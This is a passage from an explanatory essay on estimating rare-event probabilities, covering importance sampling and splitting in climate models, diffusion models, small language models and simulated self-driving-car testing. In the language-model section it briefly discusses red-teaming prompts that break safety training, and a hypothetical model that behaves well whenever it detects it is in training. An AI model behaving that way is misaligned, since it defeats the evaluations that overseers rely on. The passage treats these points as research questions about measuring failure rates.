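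Mobileye wants to minimise the average loss within the worst scenario rather than the average loss over all driving. A rare scenario then counts as much as a common one. Averaging within a scenario also keeps one mislabelled image from dominating training. *Driving The Long Tail* gives no measurements of how much Meteor improves a car's driving. The tool also starts from failures on the training data, so a danger absent from that data remains part of the missing mass unless a person or the tool proposes it.

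### Choosing the data

Other companies' experiments support Mobileye's advice to concentrate on rare situations. Zheng and colleagues chose two of 23 types of manoeuvre, both of which their model handled badly, and increased the number of examples of each while keeping the total amount of data constant. Doubling the examples reduced the path error in those manoeuvres by 9.7–16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8–32.9%.

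Under their power law, doubling the whole data set would reduce the average error by 12%, and quadrupling it by 23%. Targeted additions achieved similar gains with only hundreds or thousands of extra demonstrations, instead of millions. This comparison is rough because the errors are for different situations. The developer also has to know which situations to add.

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo tried to find rare objects automatically. They distinguished rare objects, which the model gets wrong because it has seen too few examples, from hard ones, such as a car almost hidden behind a lorry. More examples help with an oddly shaped vehicle, but may do little for one that the sensors barely detect. The team estimated how unusual each object was from the network's internal representation of it, and sent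 the most unusual ones to people for labelling.

On large vehicles, which were rare in the data, a detector trained with 13% of the human labels had an average precision of 0.44, where 1 is perfect. With the same share of labels but more of them on rare objects, the score rose to 0.57, close to the 0.60 achieved with all the labels. This method makes better use of the data but doesn't reduce the missing mass, because all the unusual vehicles were already in the recordings.

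Developers can also use scaling laws to decide what to collect. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving data into groups, estimated how quickly each group improved the model, and repeatedly added data from the most useful one. They report better results than other selection methods with up to 80% less data. Their score combines several measures of how well a car follows driving rules, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was in rare situations.

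### What people learn in a hundred hours

People learn to drive without seeing an example of every danger, which is the strongest evidence that a driver doesn't need them all. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn in less than a hundred hours. A hundred hours at 30 miles an hour is 3,000 miles, while American drivers as a group travel about 91 million miles for each death. Waymo's data set is more than 4,000 times as long as a learner's practice.

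The missing-mass calculation assumes that a model learns each kind of situation separately. A person who has never seen a sofa on the road still knows that it is solid and won't move out of the way, and that the driver behind may not have seen it. If a model groups sofas, ladders and ostriches together as obstacles to avoid, an example of one can help it handle all three. Zheng and colleagues report some generalisation of this sort in models trained on more data, which began to combine familiar elements in new scenes.

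Grouping situations can also be dangerous, because scenes containing the same objects can require different behaviour. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and a construction worker holding a pole with a stop sign on it. A car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and then go. At the worker's sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

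Learner drivers also have many years of experience with moving objects and other people before their first lesson. Vision-language models, which are trained on huge amounts of images and text, might give a car some of this background. A company may have no recording of an ostrich in the road, but the internet has plenty of pictures of ostriches. Liu and Feng consider these models promising for this reason. Mobileye argues that scaling alone is too slow, but it already uses a vision-language model in Meteor to describe its recordings and suggest why a model fails.

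Driving safely around a strange object takes more than recognising it, and some cases are rare even in a pretrained model's training data. Liu and Feng warn that such models sometimes make things up, and cite Kandpal and colleagues' paper *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. A clean test would withhold one kind of danger from all of a model's training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong storms. This is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet, because developers would have to find and remove every relevant picture and description and then retrain the model.

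Koopman points out that people can also sense that something is wrong in a situation they don't understand, and reduce the risk while they work out what to do, for example by slowing down. A car could do the same without having seen the danger before, but it would have to notice that the situation is unfamiliar. Koopman considers this far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

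## Sampling rare events on purpose

In a simulator, researchers can deliberately make the rare states that lead to a crash more common instead of waiting for them. If they record how much more common they made those states, they can still calculate how often crashes would happen without this intervention.

### Changing the odds

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then gives each sample a weight that undoes the change. Take the crash that requires six escalations in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that one episode in a million ends in a crash. Suppose an analyst alters the simulator so that each escalation has a probability of 0.5. One episode in 64 now ends in a crash. The weight of each crash is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator:

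(0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064.

About 100 crashes will occur in 6,400 episodes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.000064/6,400, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million episodes for the same accuracy.

More generally, let p(x) be the real probability of an outcome x and r(x) its probability in the altered distribution. Each outcome appears r(x)/p(x) times as often as it would in reality, and weighting it by p(x)/r(x) cancels this exactly. The analyst must be able to calculate the weights, and r(x) must be above zero for every outcome in which the event occurs.

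The ideal alteration uses the committor q, the probability of reaching the event from a given state. It replaces the probability P(x → y) of each step by

P(x → y) × q(y)/q(x).

In the chain of escalations, each escalation multiplies the committor by ten, so its altered probability is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Every episode then ends in a crash with a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single episode gives the right answer. But knowing the committor already means knowing the answer, so practical methods replace it with a guide, an approximate score for how likely each state is to lead to the rare event.

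### Copying the promising runs

Splitting changes how many runs follow each path without changing the simulator's rules. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, describe a repeated cycle in which researchers run a set of simulations forward, pick out those that have made the most progress towards the event, and copy them while stopping the others. Small disturbances make the copies diverge. Each copy has a weight below one, so that copying a run doesn't make its outcome seem more likely.

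For the six escalations, an analyst could start with 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first escalation. The analyst makes ten copies of each, gives each copy a weight of 1/10, and continues with these 1,000 runs. After six rounds, about 100 runs have crashed, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated crash probability is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, again one in a million. This takes 6,000 short stretches of simulation and gives a relative error of about 23%.

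Splitting also avoids the mistake in the earlier fog example, where an analyst measured each link on an ordinary mix of journeys and underestimated the risk about 1,600-fold. The copies start from situations that earlier escalations produced, so most of them are in fog after two rounds, even if nobody recorded the fog.

### What a poor guide costs

A poor guide makes the estimate vary more from one repetition to the next, but the estimate is still right on average because the weights cancel the bias the guide introduces. If the guide favours the wrong runs, their copies have low weights, and the few runs that reach the event have high ones.

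An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every individual study. Suppose escalations cause only half of all crashes and burst tyres cause the other half, so that the true crash probability is two in a million. The altered simulator makes escalations common but leaves burst tyres at one in a million. In more than 99% of studies with 6,400 episodes, no tyre bursts, and the analyst reports a crash probability of about one in a million, half the true value. In the remaining studies, the estimate averages about 80 times the true value.

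Repeating the study a few times would probably not reveal the problem. The estimates would agree to within about 10%, because all of them would miss the same path.

In weather models, a common guide is the current value of whatever defines the event, such as today's temperature for a heatwave. This works for an unusually hot summer, because a hot June and July contribute to it directly. It fails for sudden events. Finkel and O'Gorman point out that if researchers copy a simulation only when heavy rain begins, the storm passes before the copies have time to diverge.

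In Lorenz '96, the simplified chaotic system that Carney and colleagues also used, they tried copying runs earlier. Some of the early copies never reached the required level and had to be discarded, wasting part of the computation. The method was still about ten times as efficient as direct sampling.

### Heatwaves from a guided climate model

A forecast should guide the sampling better than the current weather does. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues use an AI emulator to make the forecasts and a physics-based climate model to simulate the weather. They call the combination AI+RES, where RES stands for rare event sampling.

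The experiments used PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run tens of thousands of times, with its climate held constant. They examined the average temperature in the first week of August over France and over the US Midwest. The emulator, adapted from Pangu-Weather, was trained on 100 simulated years to predict PlaSim's weather six hours ahead.

Each experiment began with 400 nearly identical PlaSim runs on 2 July. On 22 July, 27 July and 1 August, the emulator made 100 forecasts from the current state of each run. The average forecast temperature for the target week was the run's score. The researchers then rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. At the first selection, a run with a rescaled score s received on average

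e^(Cs)/(average of e^(Cs) over all runs)

copies, each with a weight equal to one divided by that number. C sets how strict the selection is, and was 1.6 on 22 July. If the scores follow a bell curve, a run two standard deviations above the mean gets about seven copies, each counting as a seventh of a run. An average run survives with a probability of 28%, and then counts as 3.6 runs. The later selections were slightly stricter, with weights that also allowed for the earlier ones.

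In one experiment, a run over France was among the coolest on 27 July, but the forecasts showed it warming quickly. The algorithm made many copies of it, and the temperature then rose rapidly. A guide based on the current temperature would probably have stopped that run.

Lancelin and colleagues compared the results with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs from the same starting conditions.

| Method | Runs | Agreement with the 50,000-run reference |
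|---|---|---|
| AI+RES | 400 | close up to the reference's limit of 50,000 years |
| Direct sampling | 400 | accurate up to about 50 years |
| Splitting by current temperature | 400 | levels off beyond about 100 years |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | biased even for return periods of decades |
| Extreme value fit | 400 | consistent, but with up to four times the uncertainty of AI+RES |

Splitting by current temperature made heatwaves falsely appear to have an upper limit, because it missed the paths to the strongest ones. Unlike a fitted curve, AI+RES also produces full simulations of the heatwaves. Three days before extreme heat over France, these simulations showed high pressure over the British Isles, as in the reference. The same number of ordinary runs gave a noisier picture with some false patterns.

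The agreement is convincing for return periods up to several thousand years, but less so for longer ones. The reference should contain only about five 10,000-year heatwaves and one 50,000-year heatwave, so it is imprecise there. The AI+RES curve is also the median of ten experiments, and single experiments varied more.

### How much computation it saves

The speed-up for precision is the number of ordinary runs needed to estimate a probability equally precisely, divided by 400. For the Midwest, it exceeded 100 at a return period of 10,000 years. For France, it peaked at 25 for return periods of about 2,500 years and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall is mostly chance, since they measured the variation from only ten experiments. In both regions, the method produced more than 100 times as many examples of 10,000-year heatwaves as direct sampling.

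They suspect that the precision was lower for France because soil moisture matters more there. Dry soil lets the air heat up faster. PlaSim simulates this effect, but the emulator's inputs don't include soil moisture. On 22 July, the emulator's forecasts of extreme heat were noticeably worse for France than for the Midwest. When they used PlaSim itself to make the forecasts for France, the estimates became more precise.

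With a hundredfold speed-up, 400 runs are as informative as 40,000 ordinary ones. Those 40,000 would contain about four 10,000-year heatwaves, so the relative error of a single experiment is still around 50%.

The speed-ups also leave out the computation the emulator requires. Its training data took as much simulation as nearly 1,000 of the 37-day runs. Including this would reduce a hundredfold speed-up to a little under thirtyfold for one experiment, although researchers can reuse the emulator. The forecasts add up to about 3,600 emulated days per run. Lancelin and colleagues' emulator was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, so the forecasts may well have taken longer than the runs they guided. For a climate model that is 10,000 times slower than its emulator, the forecasts would add only about 1% to the computing time.

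### Good enough to rank, unfit to count

The emulator alone gave wrong return periods because it estimated both the average temperature and its variability incorrectly. Its forecasts were still good enough to guide the climate model to accurate return periods, a task with very different requirements for a learned model than estimating them directly.

An emulator used to guide sampling only has to give higher scores to the runs that are more likely to become very hot. If it were used to estimate probabilities directly, it would have to be accurate in the far tail, where a small shift in temperature can change a return period severalfold. The rescaled scores stay exactly the same if the emulator makes every forecast two degrees too warm or exaggerates every difference between runs by half. PlaSim still determines whether a copied run becomes a heatwave, and the weights depend only on the scores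 and the number of copies.

On its own, the emulator produced heatwaves much hotter than any in its 100 years of training data, but with the wrong frequency.

A guide can still fail if it gives low scores to one whole route to the event. An emulator that had never learned how dry soil intensifies heat might lead the algorithm to stop most of the runs on that route. With PlaSim, a comparison with 50,000 ordinary runs would show this. But the method is most useful for models that need too much computing time for such a comparison. With those models, several experiments could agree and all be wrong, as with the burst tyres.

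The return periods also depend on the starting state. Every run started from one particular state on 2 July, and for France this was the state that had led to the hottest target week in the training data. A 10,000-year heatwave is therefore one that would occur once in 10,000 summers if every summer started from that state. Lancelin and colleagues suggest starting the runs in spring to remove this dependence. They don't claim that PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

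### Steering a generative model

In other studies, a learned model produces the samples. A diffusion model generates a picture or a weather map by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) introduced DireSMC, which adds a push towards the rare event at each step.

After each step, DireSMC multiplies a sample's weight by the probability of that step without the push, divided by its probability with the push. The step follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, so the ratio is easy to calculate. When a few samples have most of the total weight, the method copies them and drops many of the light ones. It therefore combines importance sampling with a form of splitting.

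"Hotter than the threshold" is a yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't indicate which way to push a sample that is still too cool. Subedi and colleagues replace it with a score that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. At each step, they apply this score to the model's best guess of the finished map. The guess is poor while the sample is mostly noise, so they increase the push gradually.

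They tested the method on an emulator that generates monthly averages of temperature, humidity, rain and wind. The target was a very hot and very dry July in the Pacific Northwest. They repeated the estimate 16 times, using 1,024 samples each time. The reference came from about ten million ordinary samples from the emulator.

| Reference probability | Average estimate/reference | Typical error of one estimate | Speed-up |
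|---|---|---|---|
| one in 320 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| one in 4,700 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| one in 72,000 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-up grows because DireSMC's error stays roughly constant as the event gets rarer. For the rarest event, direct sampling would need about 11 million samples to reach an error of 8%. The figures account for the extra computation each guided sample takes.

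At the mildest thresholds, hot and dry conditions occurred together 31 times as often as they would if they were independent, and at the most extreme, 1,384 times as often. Subedi and colleagues take this increase as a sign that the dependence strengthens in the tail, but it seems to weaken by the measure of tail dependence used for copulas. If heat and dryness are equally rare at each level, the figures imply that an extremely hot July is also extremely dry 31% of the time at the mildest thresholds and 14% at the most extreme.

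Subedi and colleagues prove that for any guide, even one that steers badly, the average estimate equals the event's probability in the samples that the diffusion model generates. Those samples contain errors from the learned model and from removing noise in a limited number of steps. In a simpler test, the error from limited steps grew as the event became rarer. The emulator also imitates a climate model, which may differ from the real climate.

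The ten million reference samples come from the same emulator, so the test shows that DireSMC samples the emulator accurately, but not whether the emulator's extremes are realistic. DireSMC reproduces any errors the emulator makes in how often extremes occur. AI+RES avoided such errors because it used an emulator only to choose which runs to continue.

### Rare outputs of language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and gave them random strings of 21 to 34 tokens (words or fragments of words). Some strings were made of hexadecimal digits, for example, and others of Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often the model would rate one particular token as the most likely to come next.

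The true probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The chosen targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so the rarest occurred only about four times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for a typical target to appear even once by chance.

Two of their methods used importance sampling. One measured how much each input token raised the target's score on average, and made the helpful tokens more common. The other moved through possible inputs by changing one token at a time and favoured inputs that gave the target a high score, so it could find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

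The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. One recorded the internal activity just before the output for 65,000 inputs and split each recording into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gave 4.3 billion artificial recordings, and the estimate was the share that would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. The other method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

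Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. The simpler version of importance sampling had the lowest average error on the one-layer model, while the version that used a random walk through inputs did best on the two larger models. With many more samples, recombination improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the assumption of independence.

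None of the methods was very accurate. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more heavily. The best average on the four-layer model was 1.48, the score for overestimating every probability about elevenfold or underestimating every one almost fourfold. They had also adjusted each method's estimates using other targets whose true probabilities they knew, which a developer facing a real rare failure couldn't do.

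In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

Their own method applies splitting to the model's internal activity, starting from typical activity and moving in stages towards activity that would produce the target. On a score that weights overestimates and underestimates equally, the method beat recombination on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination did better on scores that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about missing a dangerous output might reasonably prefer recombination.

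Like DireSMC, this method samples from an approximation. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity. They traced some severe underestimates for hexadecimal inputs to errors in the tail of that distribution.

Other successors sample full answers. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a language model by altering its internal activity, sample its answers to a given query, and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also samples whole texts from an altered distribution.

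### Finding failures and counting them

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, does not estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. If a red team finds a harmful prompt on its thousandth attempt, that doesn't mean one query in a thousand is harmful, because the attempts were not a random sample of what users ask. Weather researchers use a similar method called ensemble boosting. They rerun a simulation of the weeks before a severe event with small changes and sometimes get a worse one, but Finkel and O'Gorman note that this does not show how often such an event occurs.

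Wu and Hilton point out that a search method can become an estimation method if researchers can calculate the weights. They built one of their importance samplers this way, from a technique for finding prompts that break a model's safety training. For many searches, nobody can calculate the weights. When a person writes a prompt, for example, researchers don't know how likely that person was to write it, and often don't know how likely it is to appear in ordinary use either.

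It can also be easy to estimate the probability of an output when there is no practical way to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but if the function scrambles as thoroughly as it appears to, a random input has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it. This is why they remain interested in methods based on a model's internal activity, although importance sampling did better in their tests.

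Which of the two a developer needs depends on where the inputs come from. If a harmful answer requires a phrase that appears in one query in a trillion, ordinary users will hardly ever get that answer, and an estimate shows how small the risk is. An attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time, so its rarity in ordinary queries no longer matters.

Wu and Hilton also consider a harder case, a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is in training. They suggest estimating its probability of catastrophic behaviour over a set of inputs wide enough to include anything it might receive in use. Their experiments are much simpler, with single-token outputs and inputs made of independent random tokens.

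A search that finds no failures may have missed the regions where they occur, so it does not show that failures are rare. An importance sampler that estimates a failure probability of zero has the same weakness, even if its estimator is provably unbiased.

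## Estimating crash rates in simulated traffic

Before a self-driving car carries any passengers, its developers would like to use the same sampling methods to calculate how often it will crash. They can run the car's software in simulated traffic, but whether the crash rate is the same on real roads depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

### What the calculation assumes

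*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a car's crash rate as the probability of a crash in scenes drawn from the naturalistic distribution, meaning everything that happens in ordinary traffic, as often as it really happens. Sorting the scenes into kinds of situation gives

crash rate = Σ f(s) × P(crash in s), summed over all situations s,

where f(s) is how often situation s occurs per mile. If a car meets a sudden cut-in once every 10,000 miles and crashes in 1% of them, cut-ins add one crash per million miles.

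The estimated crash rate is accurate only if the simulator meets four conditions. It must include every relevant situation, because the estimate leaves out crashes in any that are missing. Each situation must occur as often as it does on real roads. Simulated people must behave like real ones in the last seconds before a crash, including in how they react to the car. Simulated camera and lidar data must cause the same errors in the car's software as real data, and as often.

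Errors in how often cut-ins happen and how likely each is to cause a crash can multiply, as in the chain of escalations. If a simulator halves both, it underestimates crashes from cut-ins by a factor of four.

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) shows that a self-driving car's estimated crash rate can depend heavily on how the other drivers are simulated. The researchers tested one simple self-driving model in two kinds of simulated traffic, with five million 400-metre runs (about 1.2 million miles) in each. In SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator whose drivers follow rules meant to prevent accidents, the car never crashed. In traffic modelled on recorded driving, it crashed 276 times. The sampling error on 276 crashes is only about 6%, so chance can't explain the difference.

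### Dangerous moments on Interstate 80

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) described an early use of rare-event sampling for self-driving cars in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They recreated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California and put the car under test among five others controlled by neural networks trained to imitate drivers in videos of highway traffic. They trained several networks and used the differences between them to generate a range of driving styles.

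They measured danger by time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course, and counted the runs in which this time fell below a small fraction of a second. They calculated this time from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end collisions. A different definition would have changed which events counted as most extreme.

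The cross-entropy method was used to make dangerous runs more common. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in these runs, and repeats. The altered traffic tended to box the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common, and importance weights corrected for the change.

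For a car guided by lidar, 100,000 altered runs gave an estimate of 66 dangerous events per million at one threshold, with a standard error of 15. A reference of 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 81, so the two agree. For a car that also used camera images, the altered runs gave lower estimates than ordinary runs at all four thresholds. The largest gap was 190 against 432 per million, with standard errors of 31 and 90. The lower estimates at all four thresholds could be due to chance, because they come from the same runs. But we would also expect them if the altered traffic had missed one route to a crash, as in the example of the burst tyres.

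O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated from data, and that their recordings don't show how people react to self-driving cars. They argue that the method can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the traffic model is wrong, although finding them is not enough to estimate a crash rate.

### Simulated drivers who crash as often as real ones

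Researchers disagree about how well imitation reproduces human driving near a crash. O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the kind of imitation they used matched human drivers on several measures, including collision rate. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue that simulators based on imitation can't achieve realistic statistics, and that some have far higher crash rates than real traffic. The networks learn from recordings that are overwhelmingly of normal driving, so they predict badly in dangerous situations.

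Yan and colleagues tried to fix this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They recorded its traffic with roadside sensors and trained a network to predict how all the vehicles would move together, 0.4 seconds at a time. A second network corrects movements that are about to cause a collision. Another component, the conflict critic, leaves some of these movements uncorrected, with a probability that the researchers tuned to match recorded crashes.

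In about 15,000 hours of simulation, the vehicles had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The researchers had tuned the simulator to match both the real crash rate and the mix of crash types, which weakens this agreement as evidence of its accuracy. Near misses are a better test if the researchers did not use them in the tuning. The simulator closely reproduced how near vehicles came to each other and how soon one vehicle entered a spot that another had just left.

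Near misses matter because two simulators can have the same human crash rate and still give very different answers for a self-driving car. In this invented example, the car fails to avoid a collision in 5% of dangerous cut-ins:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per million miles | 30 | 300 |
| Share that human drivers fail to avoid | 10% | 1% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
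| Self-driving car's crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 15 |

The car looks twice as safe as a human driver in simulator A and five times as dangerous in simulator B. A count of near misses could show which simulator is right, but crash records can't.

The Ann Arbor results also cover only one roundabout, which has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. To simulate a larger area, Yan and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each complicated junction and connecting the models with simpler rules. They tried this on a small network with one intersection and one roundabout, and closely matched the reference traffic. However, that reference traffic came from SUMO, so the test shows that the models can be joined but not that the resulting traffic resembles a real city's. They also warn that people may drive differently around a self-driving car.

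### Changing only the critical moments

Even with a perfect traffic model, crashes would be too rare to count directly. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test, and report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The surrounding vehicles drive normally until a critical moment, when a manoeuvre by one of them could cause a crash. The simulator then makes that manoeuvre more likely. Suppose a real driver in this position would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 times, and the simulator raises this to once in ten. A run in which the driver cuts in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. A run in which the driver doesn't gets 0.9999/0.9, or 1.111. The average weight is

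0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1.111 = 1,

so the estimate stays right on average. Multiplying the weights for every critical moment gives the weight of the whole run. Quiet moments have a weight of one because the simulator doesn't change them.

The estimate is unbiased relative to the traffic model, which puts the chance of a cut-in at one in 10,000. If the chance among real drivers is one in 5,000, then with more runs the estimate will converge on half the true rate of crashes from cut-ins.

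The simulator also has to be selective about when it makes the change. If it made the same change at 50 critical moments in each drive, only about one drive in 200 would contain no dangerous cut-in, and each of those drives would have a weight of about 190. The estimate would then depend heavily on how many of them occurred by chance. Liu and Feng say that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic for this kind of reason.

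Dense reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make these choices. Feng and colleagues remove the uninformative moments from the training data and join the critical ones together. Cars under test then meet more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). As with any guide, this network's mistakes make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

The simulator must also identify critical moments. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a version that multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash. They treat the car's own software as a black box and estimate that chance with a model of human driving instead.

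A self-driving car may fail where a human wouldn't, for example by braking hard for a shadow and being hit from behind. If the human model predicts no danger beforehand, the simulator leaves the traffic unchanged. Such crashes then remain as rare as in direct sampling, and a short test will usually miss them, as with the burst tyres. This may matter a great deal, because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

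### A thousand times the human crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulation reproduced Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has three roundabouts and six intersections with traffic lights.

The simulated human drivers crash because, at each step, they have a small chance of mistakenly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different kinds of error until the simulated crashes resembled those in Michigan's records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality.

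Liu and colleagues say this confirms the realism of the simulation, but they had tuned it to match the crash records, as Yan and colleagues had. The match also gives almost no information about fatal crashes. At the average American death rate, there is roughly one death for every 270 crashes. If the simulator produced ten times too many fatal crashes, the total crash rate would rise by only about 3%, which is close to the difference between the simulated and recorded rates.

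In around 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, a thousand times the human rate. Even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware would still look far more dangerous than a human driver. Showing that another car crashes half as often as people do would require a much more accurate model.

The estimate covers only part of the driving system. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object, which ruled out crashes caused by failures to detect an object. They also limited the test to speeds of up to 30 miles an hour, in daylight and good weather.

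Liu and colleagues found several faults worth fixing however often they occur on real roads. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid a vehicle edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

### Passing a test is not a crash rate

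Liu and colleagues separately tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, and it passed six. It failed a skill if it collided in any test case. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and used them to work out how hard a driver would have to brake in each situation. They chose 36 cases across several levels of difficulty, with more of the difficult ones, and ran each three times.

Autoware failed both skills, colliding in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 2.6% of unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty rather than their frequency, so, as with red-teaming, neither percentage is a crash rate.

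The test is meant to give 95% confidence that a car that passes every case has the skill. This assumes that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. That assumption is risky because a small change in the other vehicle's position determined whether Autoware got stuck in the roundabout.

A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software passed ten cases on the real track at Mcity, five for each of two skills. Liu and colleagues present this only as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

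They also drove a real car with Autoware on the track while a computer simulated the traffic. The car had similar kinds of crashes to those in the full simulation, but they report no crash rate from these laps. The car again received the true positions of the other vehicles, so the laps tested its decisions and movements but not its perception.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

The World Model that Waymo (2026) introduced in February mainly generates sensor data. It produces camera images and matching lidar data for scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and then trained it further to produce lidar data.

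Waymo's engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have produced.

Generating scenes on request lets Waymo test more situations, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads. An engineer can request an elephant in every simulation, but that doesn't show how often cars encounter elephants. Waymo's announcement includes neither these frequencies nor measurements of whether the car makes the same mistakes with generated data as with real data.

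A simulation can look realistic to a person and still give the wrong crash rate. Liu and Feng point out that one misclassified image may be harmless, while several in a row can lead to a crash. A pedestrian's dark clothes can affect every image in a row, like fog in the chain of escalations. Suppose a car misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. The probability of five misses in a row is one in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if the car always misses the one pedestrian in ten who wears dark clothes and never misses the others. In the second case, a simulator with the right error rate for single images would underestimate this probability by a factor of 10,000 if it treated the errors as independent.

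Mobileye uses generated scenes mainly for training. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) introduces Genario, a simulator that recreates failures found by Meteor and varies the lighting, weather and position of obstacles. According to Mobileye, Meteor does not try to find "black swan" events, meaning essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Genario can therefore train a car further on a known weakness, but it doesn't supply these missing events or show how often situations occur.

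Waymo's collision-avoidance tests compare its car with a model of an attentive human driver in the same conflict. This standard is demanding because real drivers are sometimes distracted or drunk. The comparison can show that the car does at least as well as the model in a chosen set of conflicts. To estimate a crash rate, Waymo would also need to know how often each conflict occurs, including conflicts that the car causes and an attentive human would have avoided.

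### Checking a simulator against the road

The most direct check would be to calculate a crash rate for a car that already drives on public roads and compare it with the car's actual record. Neither O'Kelly and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues, who studied Autoware, did this. Liu and colleagues consider the gap between simulation and reality one of the biggest challenges for their method, and name realistic sensor data and realistic human behaviour over long periods as the two main difficulties.

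A simulator's estimate of the overall crash rate can now be compared with real driving data. At three crashes per million miles, a fleet needs about 33 million miles to measure its crash rate to within 10%, and Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. At the average American death rate, that distance would include only about two deaths. A simulator could therefore pass a strict test on ordinary crashes while its estimate for fatal ones remained almost unchecked.

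## What robotaxi fleets have shown on the road

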